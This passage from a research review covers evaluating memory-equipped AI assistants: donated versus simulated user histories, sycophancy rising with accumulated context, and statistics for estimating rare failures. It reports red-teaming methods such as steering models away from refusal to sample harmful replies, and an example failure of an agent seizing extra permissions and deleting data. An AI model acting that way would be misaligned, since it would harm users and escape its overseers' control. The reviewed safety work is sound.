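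The same records could help an outside tester, because an export can include what ChatGPT saved and the message that prompted it. The tester could replay a donor's history through a copy of the memory software and check whether the copy saves similar notes. Both studies analysed notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, so the check would not cover the newer background process that revises memories later.

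If a model stores what it learns about a user in its weights, nobody can search the saved copy for a name and replace it. A tester would probably have to remove personal details from the history and then rebuild the state from the edited version. This extrapolates from memory stored as text, and the edited history might produce a different state.

### Controlled access or publication?

Europe is already trying a form of controlled access to search data. The Digital Markets Act requires Google to share search records with competitors, including some chatbot developers, and in July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise them and what safeguards recipients need. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) tried to find 98,501 people, such as conference speakers and athletes, in a sample of the data (*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*).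 Google confirmed matches for 0.094% of them, or about 93 people.

Each match took about three hours and cost €105, which the researchers consider too little to deter an attacker. They still judged the risk insignificant because the rate was below 0.47%, a limit they had set in advance that accounted for the safeguards on recipients. The test covered only people who had made searches, not the relatives, colleagues and others whose names they had typed. The rate could be higher for chat histories, which often describe people in more detail than searches do.

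d'Entremont and colleagues express the risk as a product:

Risk = P(someone tries to identify a person) × P(the attempt succeeds)

Removing details from the histories makes an attempt to identify someone less likely to succeed, while contracts, secure computers and staff checks make an attempt less likely in the first place. After publication, nobody can control who tries, so protection has to come entirely from changing the data. If safeguards make an attempt ten times less likely, an evaluator could use histories in which an attempt is ten times more likely to succeed, at the same overall risk, and so keep more of the details that a memory test needs.

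Publishing the test histories lets anyone repeat the test. But developers can also train on public conversations, as Zhao and colleagues did with WildChat, so the histories may already be in a candidate model's training data. Published histories are also hard to withdraw if a donor changes their mind. Deletion can be impossible even in a private archive. The donors in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) agreed that researchers could not delete their histories on request, because nobody kept a record of which history belonged to whom.

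For histories that cover months of use, controlled access seems the better choice. Outside evaluators could choose the sample, write the probes, run the test on the company's computers and take away only failure rates for groups of users. A second team would need access to the same histories, so the company would have to keep them for a fixed period with the donors' consent. Both teams could also run the test on a public collection such as WildChat or RealCompanion, which would let anyone with access to the model check whether the company's software produces the same results.

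## Can simulated users stand in for months of real use?

Long histories from real users are scarce and mostly private, so testers often generate them instead. A simulated user is a program, usually a language model, that plays a person over one or many sessions. It can talk to the candidate model directly, which makes the history on-policy, and it can produce months of conversation far faster than a person could. But simulated histories help predict the failure rate in deployment only if the candidate behaves after them much as it would after real use.

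### Building a simulated user

Before the first conversation, designers usually write a profile of the simulated user, covering things like age, job and tastes, and a timeline of life events that change some of it. A program keeps a record, hidden from the assistant, of what is currently true about the user. Each session reveals a small part of this record, and at chosen points the tester presents probes whose correct answers follow from the full record.

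Suppose a tester invents Marta, a nurse who works nights, and gives her three sessions.

| Date | Life event | What Marta writes about | Hidden record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | She starts a diet | Asks for vegetarian dinners that suit night shifts and keep her under 1,400 calories a day | Works nights, vegetarian, wants at most 1,400 calories a day |
| 10 April | None | Asks how to fix a slow puncture | Unchanged |
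| 22 May | Her doctor says she has lost too much weight | Mentions that she has stopped counting calories and asks about breakfast after a night shift | Works nights, vegetarian, no calorie limit |

On 1 June the tester uses a probe in which Marta asks for a week of meals. A good reply suggests vegetarian meals that fit her shifts, and ignores the old limit. The April session contains nothing for the assistant to remember, but real histories contain many such conversations, and the assistant has to find the useful facts among them.

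Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, propose a score for probes like this one:

Score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

P is the share of required current facts that the reply uses, and A is the share of outdated facts that it avoids. The weight λ is the fraction of the facts the tester checks that are outdated. Marta's probe has two current facts and one outdated one, so λ is 1/3. A vegetarian plan that suits her shifts but keeps the outdated 1,400-calorie limit scores 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. A generic plan with meat, ordinary mealtimes and no limit scores 0, although it is much less likely to harm her. A safety tester should therefore report the use of outdated facts separately.

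If the assistant applies the old limit, the tester also has to check that Marta mentioned her doctor, because the program playing her may have left it out. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a test with 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts. The user asks for ordinary help on a topic close to one of the facts, and a separate check rejects any request that gives the fact away. If a fact is missing from the assistant's memory afterwards, language models look for the reason. The request may have left no opening for the fact to come up, the assistant may never have approached the topic, the user may have been too reserved, or the fact may have been lost from memory.

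Assistants in this test completed nearly every request, even without memory. But the memory systems scored only about 0.6 out of 1 on how well the hidden facts could be reconstructed from them. A tester who measured only completed requests would have seen no difference between a good memory and none.

### Memora, LifeSim and AMemGym

Uddin and colleagues use their score in Memora, a benchmark that follows ten invented professionals over a week, a month or a quarter. A program decides when each person's preferences, activities and goals appear, change or lapse. In the quarterly version, each person has about 1,170 changes, of which 63% add a fact, 18% update one and 19% delete one. Language models then write both sides of each conversation. Three more models check that the conversation contains the intended change and no other new facts, and all three must accept it. This process gives a precise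 record of when each fact was true. The models tested on Memora frequently used facts that were no longer true.

Duan, Huang and Wei (2026), in *LifeSim*, put more effort into why a person asks for help at all. Their user has beliefs, desires and intentions, an idea from philosophical work on practical reasoning. Beliefs cover the person's profile and current situation, including the time, place and weather, and the places come from records of real people's movements. A program retrieves nine possible requests, removes any that contradict the situation and ranks the rest. It then draws one with this probability, where r_i is the rank of request i:

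P(i) = e^(−r_i) / Σ_k e^(−r_k)

If all nine requests remain, the top one has a 63% chance of being chosen and the second has a 23% chance, so the simulated user is fairly predictable. The program also infers the user's emotion before each message and detects when the assistant repeats itself.

LifeSim's rule for when simulated users make requests is less convincing. At each point on a user's route, the chance of a request is 1/(1 + e^(−ΔT)), where ΔT is the time since their last request. Since ΔT can't be negative, the chance is never below 50%, so every simulated user is a frequent user.

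AMemGym writes its probes first and builds the history from them. For each profile, a language model writes questions the person might ask and lists the facts a personal answer would need. Life events then change those facts, prepared opening messages hint at them, and GPT-4.1 continues the conversation as the user. Cheng and colleagues also give each assistant the true facts directly, to see how well it could do with a perfect memory. Every model they tested scored above 0.8 with those facts, but without them most fell below half of their own best score as the history grew.

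| | Memora | LifeSim | AMemGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 10 | 120, of whom 100 have long histories | 20 |
| History per user | About 1,990 sessions in the quarterly version | Up to 10 conversations, about 14,000 tokens | About 47 sessions, 60,000 to 140,000 tokens |
| Who writes the assistant's earlier replies | Another language model | Another language model | The candidate model |
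| What changes over time | Preferences, activities and goals | Circumstances, but not long-term preferences | Any fact that a test question needs |
| Main omission | The candidate's effect on the user | Changes of mind, such as Marta's | Facts that no test question needs |

The 38 students in the study by Jain and colleagues produced about 34,000 tokens each in two weeks. At that pace, LifeSim's longest histories represent about six days of use, and AMemGym's represent one to two months. Memora's histories are too dense, with about 22 sessions a day. Its simulated users have four times as many conversations in three months as the ChatGPT donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues had in about two years. The published Memora histories therefore don't resemble three months of a typical person's use, though a tester could apply Memora's method with a slower schedule.

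Another option is to have people role-play the history and use a simulator only for the final test. In *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026), people role-played the earlier sessions of 161 tasks, such as bookings and orders, and a language model played the user in the test. The assistants' most common mistake was skipping a check, such as looking up the user's current membership, apparently because they treated information from earlier sessions as still up to date. Human role-play is slower and more expensive than simulation, though, and the players still follow a script.

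### Do simulated users write like real ones?

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of ratings from real and simulated conversations. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine assistants on either a mathematics problem or a document. GPT-4o then played the same users with the same assistants and rated how well each assistant had done. The researchers compared its ratings with the people's ratings across 27 groups of conversations, such as those with one assistant on problems of one difficulty.

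| | Mathematics tutoring | Writing documents |
|---|---|---|
| Words per message, real users | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| Words per message, simulator without a profile | 89.5 | 123.9 |
| Words per message, simulator with a profile | 23.5 | 58.2 |
| Rank correlation with human ratings, without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Rank correlation with human ratings, with a profile | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Rank correlation when GPT-4o rates the real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |

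The last row gives a ceiling, because GPT-4o doesn't fully agree with people even about the same conversation. Replacing the real user with a simulated one lowered agreement from that ceiling by 0.06 in tutoring and 0.19 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with more than $5 for a real one, which makes that loss worth accepting when comparing assistants within a single session.

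However, the researchers took these profiles from the same conversations that the simulator was recreating, so the profiles included how each person wrote and which ideas they found difficult. A tester who invents Marta doesn't have this information. Part of the correlation in writing may also come from an easy distinction, since people disliked two of the nine assistants and rated the other seven similarly. All 909 conversations were single sessions, so they can't show whether a simulated person stays believable over months.

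Invented profiles did much less well in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,000 real conversations from public logs and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. They compared whole groups of conversations, since a single polite message looks natural but a population in which nearly everyone is polite does not. For categories such as types of feedback, they measured the gap with the total variation distance:

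D = ½ Σ_c |p_real(c) − p_sim(c)|

Here p(c) is the share of category c, so D is 0 when real and simulated users have the same shares. The table gives D as a percentage.

| User | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | | |
| UserLM, trained on real users' messages | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, told to be "a human user" | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
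| GPT-4o mini, with an invented profile | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, told to be "a human user" | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, with an invented profile | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Adding an invented profile made each of these simulators less realistic in how much it wrote and how much it revealed, probably because a language model given a biography tends to use it. These profiles only described who the person was, whereas Dou and colleagues' profiles also described how the person writes, including how briefly. UserLM came closest to real behaviour, but some of the 1,000 conversations came from WildChat, the collection its developers used to train it.

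In a test of accumulated state, a simulated user who reveals too much is a more serious problem than one who writes too much. Suppose a real user has a 5% chance of mentioning an allergy in any session, and a simulated one has a 20% chance. After ten sessions, 40% of real users have mentioned it, compared with 89% of simulated ones. An assistant that fails only when it doesn't know about the allergy would look much safer in the test than in real use. The difference shrinks over hundreds of sessions, so a simulator can be more misleading about the first month than about the first year.

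### Do easier users hide failures?

Simulated users also change how often an assistant succeeds. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same assistant. The assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulator with the highest success rate lowered the failure rate from 36.4% to 22.2%, which would hide about two in five failures.

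The transcripts suggest why. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. Simulators tended to give all the details at the start and to try another approach when something went wrong, whereas people complained. The four simulators specially trained to imitate users gave lower success rates than people did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. More capable language models were not reliably more realistic customers.

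Over months, an easy-going user could make a model look worse instead of better. Suppose an assistant writes a false note about 1% of users without one in each session, and a user who has a false note gets it corrected with probability c per session. The share of users with a false note eventually settles at:

0.01 / (0.01 + c)

The share is 4.8% if real users correct the note in 20% of sessions, and 16.7% if simulated users do so in only 5%. These rates are invented, and no study cited here has measured them, but they show that a bias found in single sessions may reverse once state accumulates.

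### When the assistant helps the simulator remember

A simulator can also make mistakes that look like the assistant's, and how often this happens depends partly on the assistant. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (Teja, Talur and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulator on 500 long sets of travel instructions. A typical set might involve booking a hotel, then trying several trains in order, then falling back on a taxi, then reserving a restaurant for an hour after arrival. Each set required 11 to 38 steps, and the simulator passed only if it followed every step exactly.

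The researchers fixed in advance which bookings would succeed and varied only the wording of the assistant's replies. The language model Qwen3 235B simulated the user throughout.

| What the assistant's replies contained | Workflows completed | Completed when the simulator kept written notes |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the task and whether it succeeded | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Only whether it succeeded | 72.6% | 93.2% |
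| Every option tried so far | 82.0% | 90.6% |
| Details of the latest attempt, plus new suggestions after a failure | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Details of the latest attempt | 92.8% | 94.2% |

When the assistant repeated the details, the simulator could read which options it had already tried instead of keeping track of them. With terse replies, it often skipped an option or moved on too soon. A tester comparing two equally good assistants would therefore rate the terse one lower because of the simulator's mistakes. People may also lose their place less often when an assistant repeats the details, so part of the difference could also appear with real users, but the study included no human users.

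For the right-hand column, before every message the simulator wrote notes on its current task, what it had tried, how each attempt had turned out and what to do next. Recording the outcomes was essential, because when the notes listed only tried and untried options, the simulator completed just 35% of workflows, often because it kept booking taxis after it already had one. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, did much worse with the notes, completing only 16.8% of workflows compared with 25.2% without them. Even with notes, the larger model made more mistakes as the workflows became longer.

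These were single conversations, and over months the simulator would have much more to keep track of. Memora and AMemGym reduce the problem by storing the user's facts in a separate record. In AMemGym, people checked 748 statements from 40 conversations and found that 99.2% agreed with that record. A tester could run the same check for each candidate model and reject a comparison in which the simulator was less accurate with one of them.

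### Does it matter whether the history is real?

Jain and colleagues come closest to testing whether a real history changes a model's behaviour more than an artificial one. Their 38 participants used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, as they would normally use an assistant, and sent about 90 queries each. Each person had one continuous conversation, which built up a single long context.

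The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from an online forum, whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered in four conditions:

- **No context:** The model saw only the request for advice.
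- **Synthetic context:** The researchers joined short, unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated until they were as long as a participant's history. They contained no personal details.
- **Real context:** The model saw a participant's own two weeks of conversation.
- **Memory profile:** The model saw a summary of what that conversation revealed about the participant, with an instruction to personalise its answer.

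The first column of figures below is the share of sycophantic replies without context, and the others give the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No context | Synthetic context | Real context | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | No increase reported | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
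| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No increase reported | No significant change | No significant change |

For Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini, synthetic contexts not based on any person had nearly the same effect as a real user's history, so length alone may account for much of the increase in those two models. For Llama, the real history had a clearly larger effect. But Llama's figures are the least reliable, because the researchers had to exclude the cases where it produced nonsense, which happened with 55% of the synthetic contexts and 38% of the real ones.

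How a system stored the history mattered more than whether the history was real. Gemini's sycophancy rose by 12 points when it read a participant's conversations and by 45 when it read a summary of them. The instruction to personalise could account for some of that, and testing an empty profile with the same instruction would have separated the two explanations. Either way, a tester who simulates a user perfectly but uses a different memory system from the product's could misjudge sycophancy by more than the 12 points the conversations added. The researchers couldn't test commercial memory features because companies don't offer them through their developer interfaces.

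GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either kind of real information about the user, so the effect isn't universal, though a study with 38 participants could have missed a small change. The regression behind these estimates also let the effect of context vary with gender, politics and how well the model understood the participant, but none of these made a significant difference to the advice.

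In a second experiment, the results depended much more on who the user was. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political issues with and without each participant's history, and the participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but the match improved by up to about half a point on a four-point scale when the model had correctly inferred the participant's politics. Generic text couldn't have revealed this effect. A simulated user who talks too freely about politics could exaggerate it, because that user's views would be unusually easy to infer.

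All the participants were students at American colleges, and two weeks is a short time. The histories came from one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, so the other four models were tested on conversations they had not produced. A more sycophantic assistant might have drawn different messages from the same students, and might have become even more sycophantic in response. Because the synthetic context was not a simulated user, the study does not show whether a well-made simulated student would have produced the same changes as a real one.

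### What does a realistic conversation establish?

Automatic realism scores often measure something other than resemblance to real users. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because longer conversations with more follow-up questions scored higher. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) scores whether each message fits the simulator's own profile, goal and knowledge. Marta could pass this check in every session without behaving like a real nurse.

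Making the text more lifelike doesn't necessarily make the test more accurate. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found. Some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall score for resembling them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The gap between the assistant's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over tasks of different difficulty, grew from 0.18 to 0.29. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and a better prompt might still work. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, text that resembled no one's history had nearly the same effect as real histories in two models.

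Realistic text has some value as evidence. If the candidate gives Marta a dangerous meal plan after a plausible conversation, the tester has found a real fault and can change one session at a time to see what causes it. The tester can also use the hidden record to tell whether the candidate forgot a fact or never knew it, which is often impossible with a real log. But finding a fault doesn't show how often people will encounter it. In the formula R = Σ P(s) f(s), simulated users can help measure f(s), the failure rate in a given state. The shares P(s) have to come from real use, because otherwise they only reflect the mix of simulated users the tester chose to create.

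*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) recommends validating the simulated user before using its conversations to judge an assistant. To do this for accumulated state, a tester could take people who have agreed to share long histories, build a simulated counterpart for each from the first month of their history, and let both histories continue for several months. The tester would then give the candidate model the same probes after each history. If the failure rates agree for different kinds of user and lengths of history, the simulator is good enough for those probes, even if a reader could easily tell the real and simulated histories apart. The real histories would need to come from use of the candidate or a closely related model. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the simulator's errors with errors caused by another model's replies.

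Simulated users would need separate validation for testing models that change their weights during use. A memory system that stores notes might record the same fact from a simulated nurse's three long, polite messages as from a real nurse's three short ones. A model that trains on the conversations would also learn from their wording, so the simulator's writing habits could become part of the model's state. The evidence here comes from assistants with fixed weights, so we can't use it to estimate how large that effect would be.

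## How can rare histories be sampled and still counted correctly?

Some failures occur only after histories that very few users have, so a test that samples users in their real proportions may never reach them. Suppose a tester runs n independent histories and none ends in a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

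(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 histories without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 3,300. Lowering that bound to 1 in a million would take 3 million histories without a failure, many of them months long. A tester can use far fewer by running dangerous histories more often than they occur in real use and correcting the count afterwards. A tester can also save states that are already on the way to a failure and continue from copies of them.

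### Oversampling a dangerous pattern

Let P(h) be the probability of history h in real use, f(h) the chance that the model fails after it, and G(h) the probability that the test samples it. The failure rate is then:

R = Σ_h P(h) f(h) = Σ_h G(h) × [P(h) / G(h)] × f(h)

The last expression is an average over the test's own histories, with each failure multiplied by P(h)/G(h). This factor is the importance weight, w(h). If y_i is 1 when history i ends in a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n histories is:

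Estimate of R = (1/n) Σ_i w(h_i) y_i

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses the same identity for rare replies. The estimate is right on average for any choice of G, as long as G(h) is above zero for every history that can occur in real use and end in a failure.

Nobody knows the probability of one particular six-month history. The tester can avoid needing it by using stratified sampling and taking extra histories from the rare groups. Each history is then weighted by its group's share of real users divided by that group's share of the test.

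Suppose 0.1% of users share an unusual pattern, such as repeatedly correcting the assistant's list of their medicines, and the model fails with 5% of them but only 0.001% of everyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.001 × 5% + 0.999 × 0.001%, or about 0.006%. In 10,000 histories drawn at random from all users, the tester can expect 10 with the pattern. Those 10 would produce an average of 0.5 failures and the rest about 0.1, so more than half of such tests would find no failures.

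If the tester draws half of the 10,000 histories from the rare pattern, those 5,000 produce about 250 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so together they count as half a failure per 10,000 histories, the correct rate. The histories from everyone else have a weight of about 2.

The next table shows how the choice affects precision. Each error is a standard deviation, as a percentage of the true value.

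| Histories with the pattern, out of 10,000 | 10 | 650 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures among them | 0.5 | 32.5 | 250 |
| Error in the pattern's contribution | 141% | 18% | 6% |
| Error in the overall rate | 129% | 56% | 75% |
| Upper bound for everyone else if none of them fails | 0.030% | 0.032% | 0.060% |

With 5,000 histories, the tester measures the pattern's contribution very well but knows less about other users. They account for only a sixth of all failures, but the test will probably contain none of those failures, and any it does contain counts twice. The overall rate is most precise with about 650 histories from the pattern. Even then, the typical error is 56%, because studying the pattern more closely adds no information about other users. It is therefore better to report the two groups separately. With the half-and-half test, the tester could usually say that the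 pattern adds about 0.005% to the overall rate and that the failure rate among other users is below 0.06%.

Finding 5,000 real users with this pattern would require searching the histories of about 5 million people. Searching logs takes much less compute than running a candidate model on them, so a company with a popular assistant could do it. A smaller company would have to rely on validated simulated users.

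### When the weights are wrong

A mistake in P(h) biases the estimate, and running more histories does not correct it. If the tester believes the pattern occurs in 1% of users when it actually occurs in 0.1%, each of the 250 failures gets a weight of 0.02 and the estimate rises to 0.051%, more than eight times the true rate. If the tester believes it occurs in 0.01%, the estimate falls to 0.0015%, a quarter of the true rate.

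The tester can measure the pattern's share from user logs without running the model. In a random sample of 100,000 users, about 100 would have the pattern, which is enough to estimate its share to within about 10%. A feature that has not launched has no logs, so the tester should report the failure rate for several plausible shares.

The result is also wrong if the test never samples the dangerous pattern. If a tester's simulated users never correct their list of medicines, the estimate settles at 0.001%, a sixth of the true rate, and nothing in the results looks suspicious. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small artificial example in which the test concentrates on one half of the possible failures. Most batches had no samples from the other half, so the weights looked even and the estimate looked reliable.

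One safeguard is to draw part of every test from ordinary use. If half of the histories come from random users, G(h) is at least half of P(h), so no weight can exceed 2. The estimate is then right on average, but the tester may still miss the problem. The 5,000 ordinary histories would include about five with the dangerous pattern, and more than three quarters of such tests would produce no failures from it.

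### Splitting a long history into stages

Oversampling requires a tester to know which pattern to look for. If a failure develops gradually, the tester can use multilevel splitting, a technique from statistical physics and particle simulation. Suppose an assistant stores a wrong note about a user's medicines, then repeats the mistake in a reply, then keeps the note despite a correction, and finally recommends a dangerous combination. If each of these four stages has a 10% chance of happening once any earlier stages have happened, the failure occurs in 1 history in 10,000.

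The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run 1,000 histories from the beginning. About 100 reach the first stage, and the tester saves each state at that moment.
2. Copy the saved states until there are 1,000 again, and continue each copy until it reaches the second stage or the test period ends.
3. Do the same for the third and fourth stages.
4. Multiply the four success rates.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the general formula, in which reaching stage 0 is certain and stage K is the failure:

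P(failure) = Π_k P(stage k | stage k−1)

If N runs start at each stage and their outcomes are independent, the relative error is roughly:

√[ Σ_k (1 − p_k) / (N p_k) ] = √[ 4 × 0.9 / (1,000 × 0.1) ] ≈ 19%

Here p_k is the chance of reaching stage k from the stage before. The relative error of direct sampling is √[(1 − p)/(np)]. With p = 0.0001, direct sampling needs about 278,000 full histories to reduce this error to 19%. Splitting reaches the same error with 4,000 runs, about 70 times fewer, and three quarters of those runs start partway through a history.

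The gain depends on how well the stages measure progress towards the failure. Suppose only 1% of the states that reach the first stage can go further. There is then a 37% chance that a set of 100 saved states contains none of them, in which case the estimated failure rate would be zero. The stages also have to cover every route to the failure. If the assistant can recommend the combination without having stored a wrong note, the product of the stage probabilities leaves those cases out.

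Each copy has to contain everything that can affect later replies, and the copies have to be able to develop differently. If the model always chooses its most likely words and the simulated user follows a script, ten copies will produce the same conversation ten times. The user has to be simulated because a real person can't live through the next three months ten times. A tester could keep the starting states realistic by taking them from real histories and simulating only what follows, but the result would still depend on how the simulated users behave.

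### How much does the measure of progress matter?

The closest experiment with a language model splits single replies instead of long histories. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model at intervals while it writes many replies to the same prompt. They group the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to end in a failure, then copy replies in groups that have few and drop some from groups that have many. The copies share their group's total weight, so the estimate is right on average even if the grouping doesn't predict failures at all.

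However, a useless grouping makes sampling very inefficient. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and toxic continuations counted as failures. The table shows how many samples direct sampling would need for each sample used by the paper's method.

| How the method groups unfinished stories | Direct samples needed per sample |
|---|---|
| The model's internal activity at first, then a toxicity score | 2.16 |
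| A toxicity score throughout | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.18 |

Only the first grouping was better than direct sampling. An unfinished story usually contains nothing toxic yet, so the score was of little use early on, but the model's internal activity contained some information about how the story would continue. With random groups, 91% of repetitions produced no toxic story.

The best result in the table is still far below the seventyfold gain in the ideal example. The comparison is also fairly rough, because the reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000 came from about a million direct samples, which works out at only 13 toxic stories.

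The method had a clearer advantage when the definition of a failure changed. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic and reused the old samples. Estimates from the mixed groupings stayed within 3% of the new reference rate. But two methods that had steered the model towards the original, narrower failure gave estimates about 60% too low. A company that revises its grading instructions after a test would have the same problem if its samples covered only failures under the old instructions.

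Many failures have no obvious measure of progress. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that an agent either tries to hack a website or it doesn't. Yang and colleagues suggest searching for something the failure requires. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting data, the search can aim for any delete command, including harmless attempts without the permissions.

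For an assistant with stored text memory, a wrong note could play the same role, because the tester can read and check the notes. A model that stores what it learns in its weights has no notes to read, so a tester could instead probe a copy of it after each session, but nobody has shown that this would predict failures months later.

### Rare failures in language models

The main experiments on estimating rare failures in language models sample single prompts or single replies, not long histories. Wu and Hilton defined the problem in a very simple form. They fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, random strings of about 20 to 35 tokens from eight artificial distributions, such as English words or Python code. The rare event was one particular token being the model's top choice for the next token.

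The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random strings per distribution to find each token's true probability, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls. Importance sampling, which searched for strings that made the token more likely and weighted the results, came closest to the true probabilities. A method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity came second, and both beat ordinary sampling.

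Searching can miss every string that triggers the event. Parulekar and Liu used the same models and found that search-based importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. They avoided most of these zeros by applying multilevel splitting to the model's internal activity. However, their method depends on a statistical approximation of that activity, and its estimates were sometimes far below the true value.

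Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied harmful replies from full chat models, using 313 harmful requests and five models with up to about 14 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely reply, it helped with 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 random replies to each request, it helped at least once with 74% of them.

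One method reduces the number of replies needed by sampling from an unsafe version of each model, made by shifting the model's internal activity away from refusal. It weights each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. At that probability, the reference sample of 10,000 replies contains only about one harmful reply, so the evidence for the method's accuracy is stronger for more common failures.

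Small changes in wording had a large effect. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B from 0.02% to 45%. If the wording of one sentence can matter this much, a failure rate measured after one carefully built history may be a poor estimate of the rate for similar users.

Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by retraining a copy of the model to produce them. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. The test used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters and simple events, such as the appearance of a certain token. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, 95% of estimates for the rarest events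 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to tell 1 in a million from 1 in a billion, but not to compare two similar models.

These methods alter the model to make failures more common, which also makes the remaining replies less natural. Xun and colleagues measured this by generating a billion replies from a small Qwen model to collect real examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. They then tested whether various methods could produce similar examples with little compute. Prompting used little compute but gave an unrepresentative selection. Fine-tuning on real examples gave a more representative one, but it outperformed the methods that used less compute only after about a million model calls.

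### Forecasting from the worst queries

A tester can try to forecast a rare failure from near misses instead of searching for it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They take the ten highest probabilities in the sample, convert each probability p to the score −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of the number of queries. They then use the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries.

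For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million (10^−6), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 100,000 (10^−5). If the exponent keeps shrinking by a sixth with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 1 in 15,000 (10^−4.17), and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 3,000 (10^−3.47).

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. To save computation, they measured the probability of one specific sentence in most of these tests, instead of the probability of harmful information in general.

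The forecast also assumes that future queries resemble the sampled ones, which is a strong assumption when users adapt to a model. To apply the method to accumulated state, a tester could treat each saved state as a query, measure how often the model fails from it, and predict the failure rate of the worst state among a million users. Jones and colleagues did not test this use. States get older after launch, so a line fitted to one-month histories could be wrong for one-year histories.

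### From single prompts to long histories

Angell and colleagues sketch how to extend their method to a conversation of n turns with a simulated user. The weight becomes a product over the turns, where p is the original model, q the unsafe version and c_t the user's message:

w = Π_t p(y_t | c_1…c_t, y_1…y_(t−1)) / q(y_t | c_1…c_t, y_1…y_(t−1))

They did not run this version. It would have the same problems as the weights that correct for a different model, because the products become extremely uneven in long conversations and the unsafe version's replies would affect the accumulated state.

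For long histories, it is usually safer to change which users the test samples than to change the model. In the medicines example, the candidate model writes all of its own replies, so the weight depends only on how common the pattern is. It stays at 0.002 whether the history contains ten messages or ten thousand.

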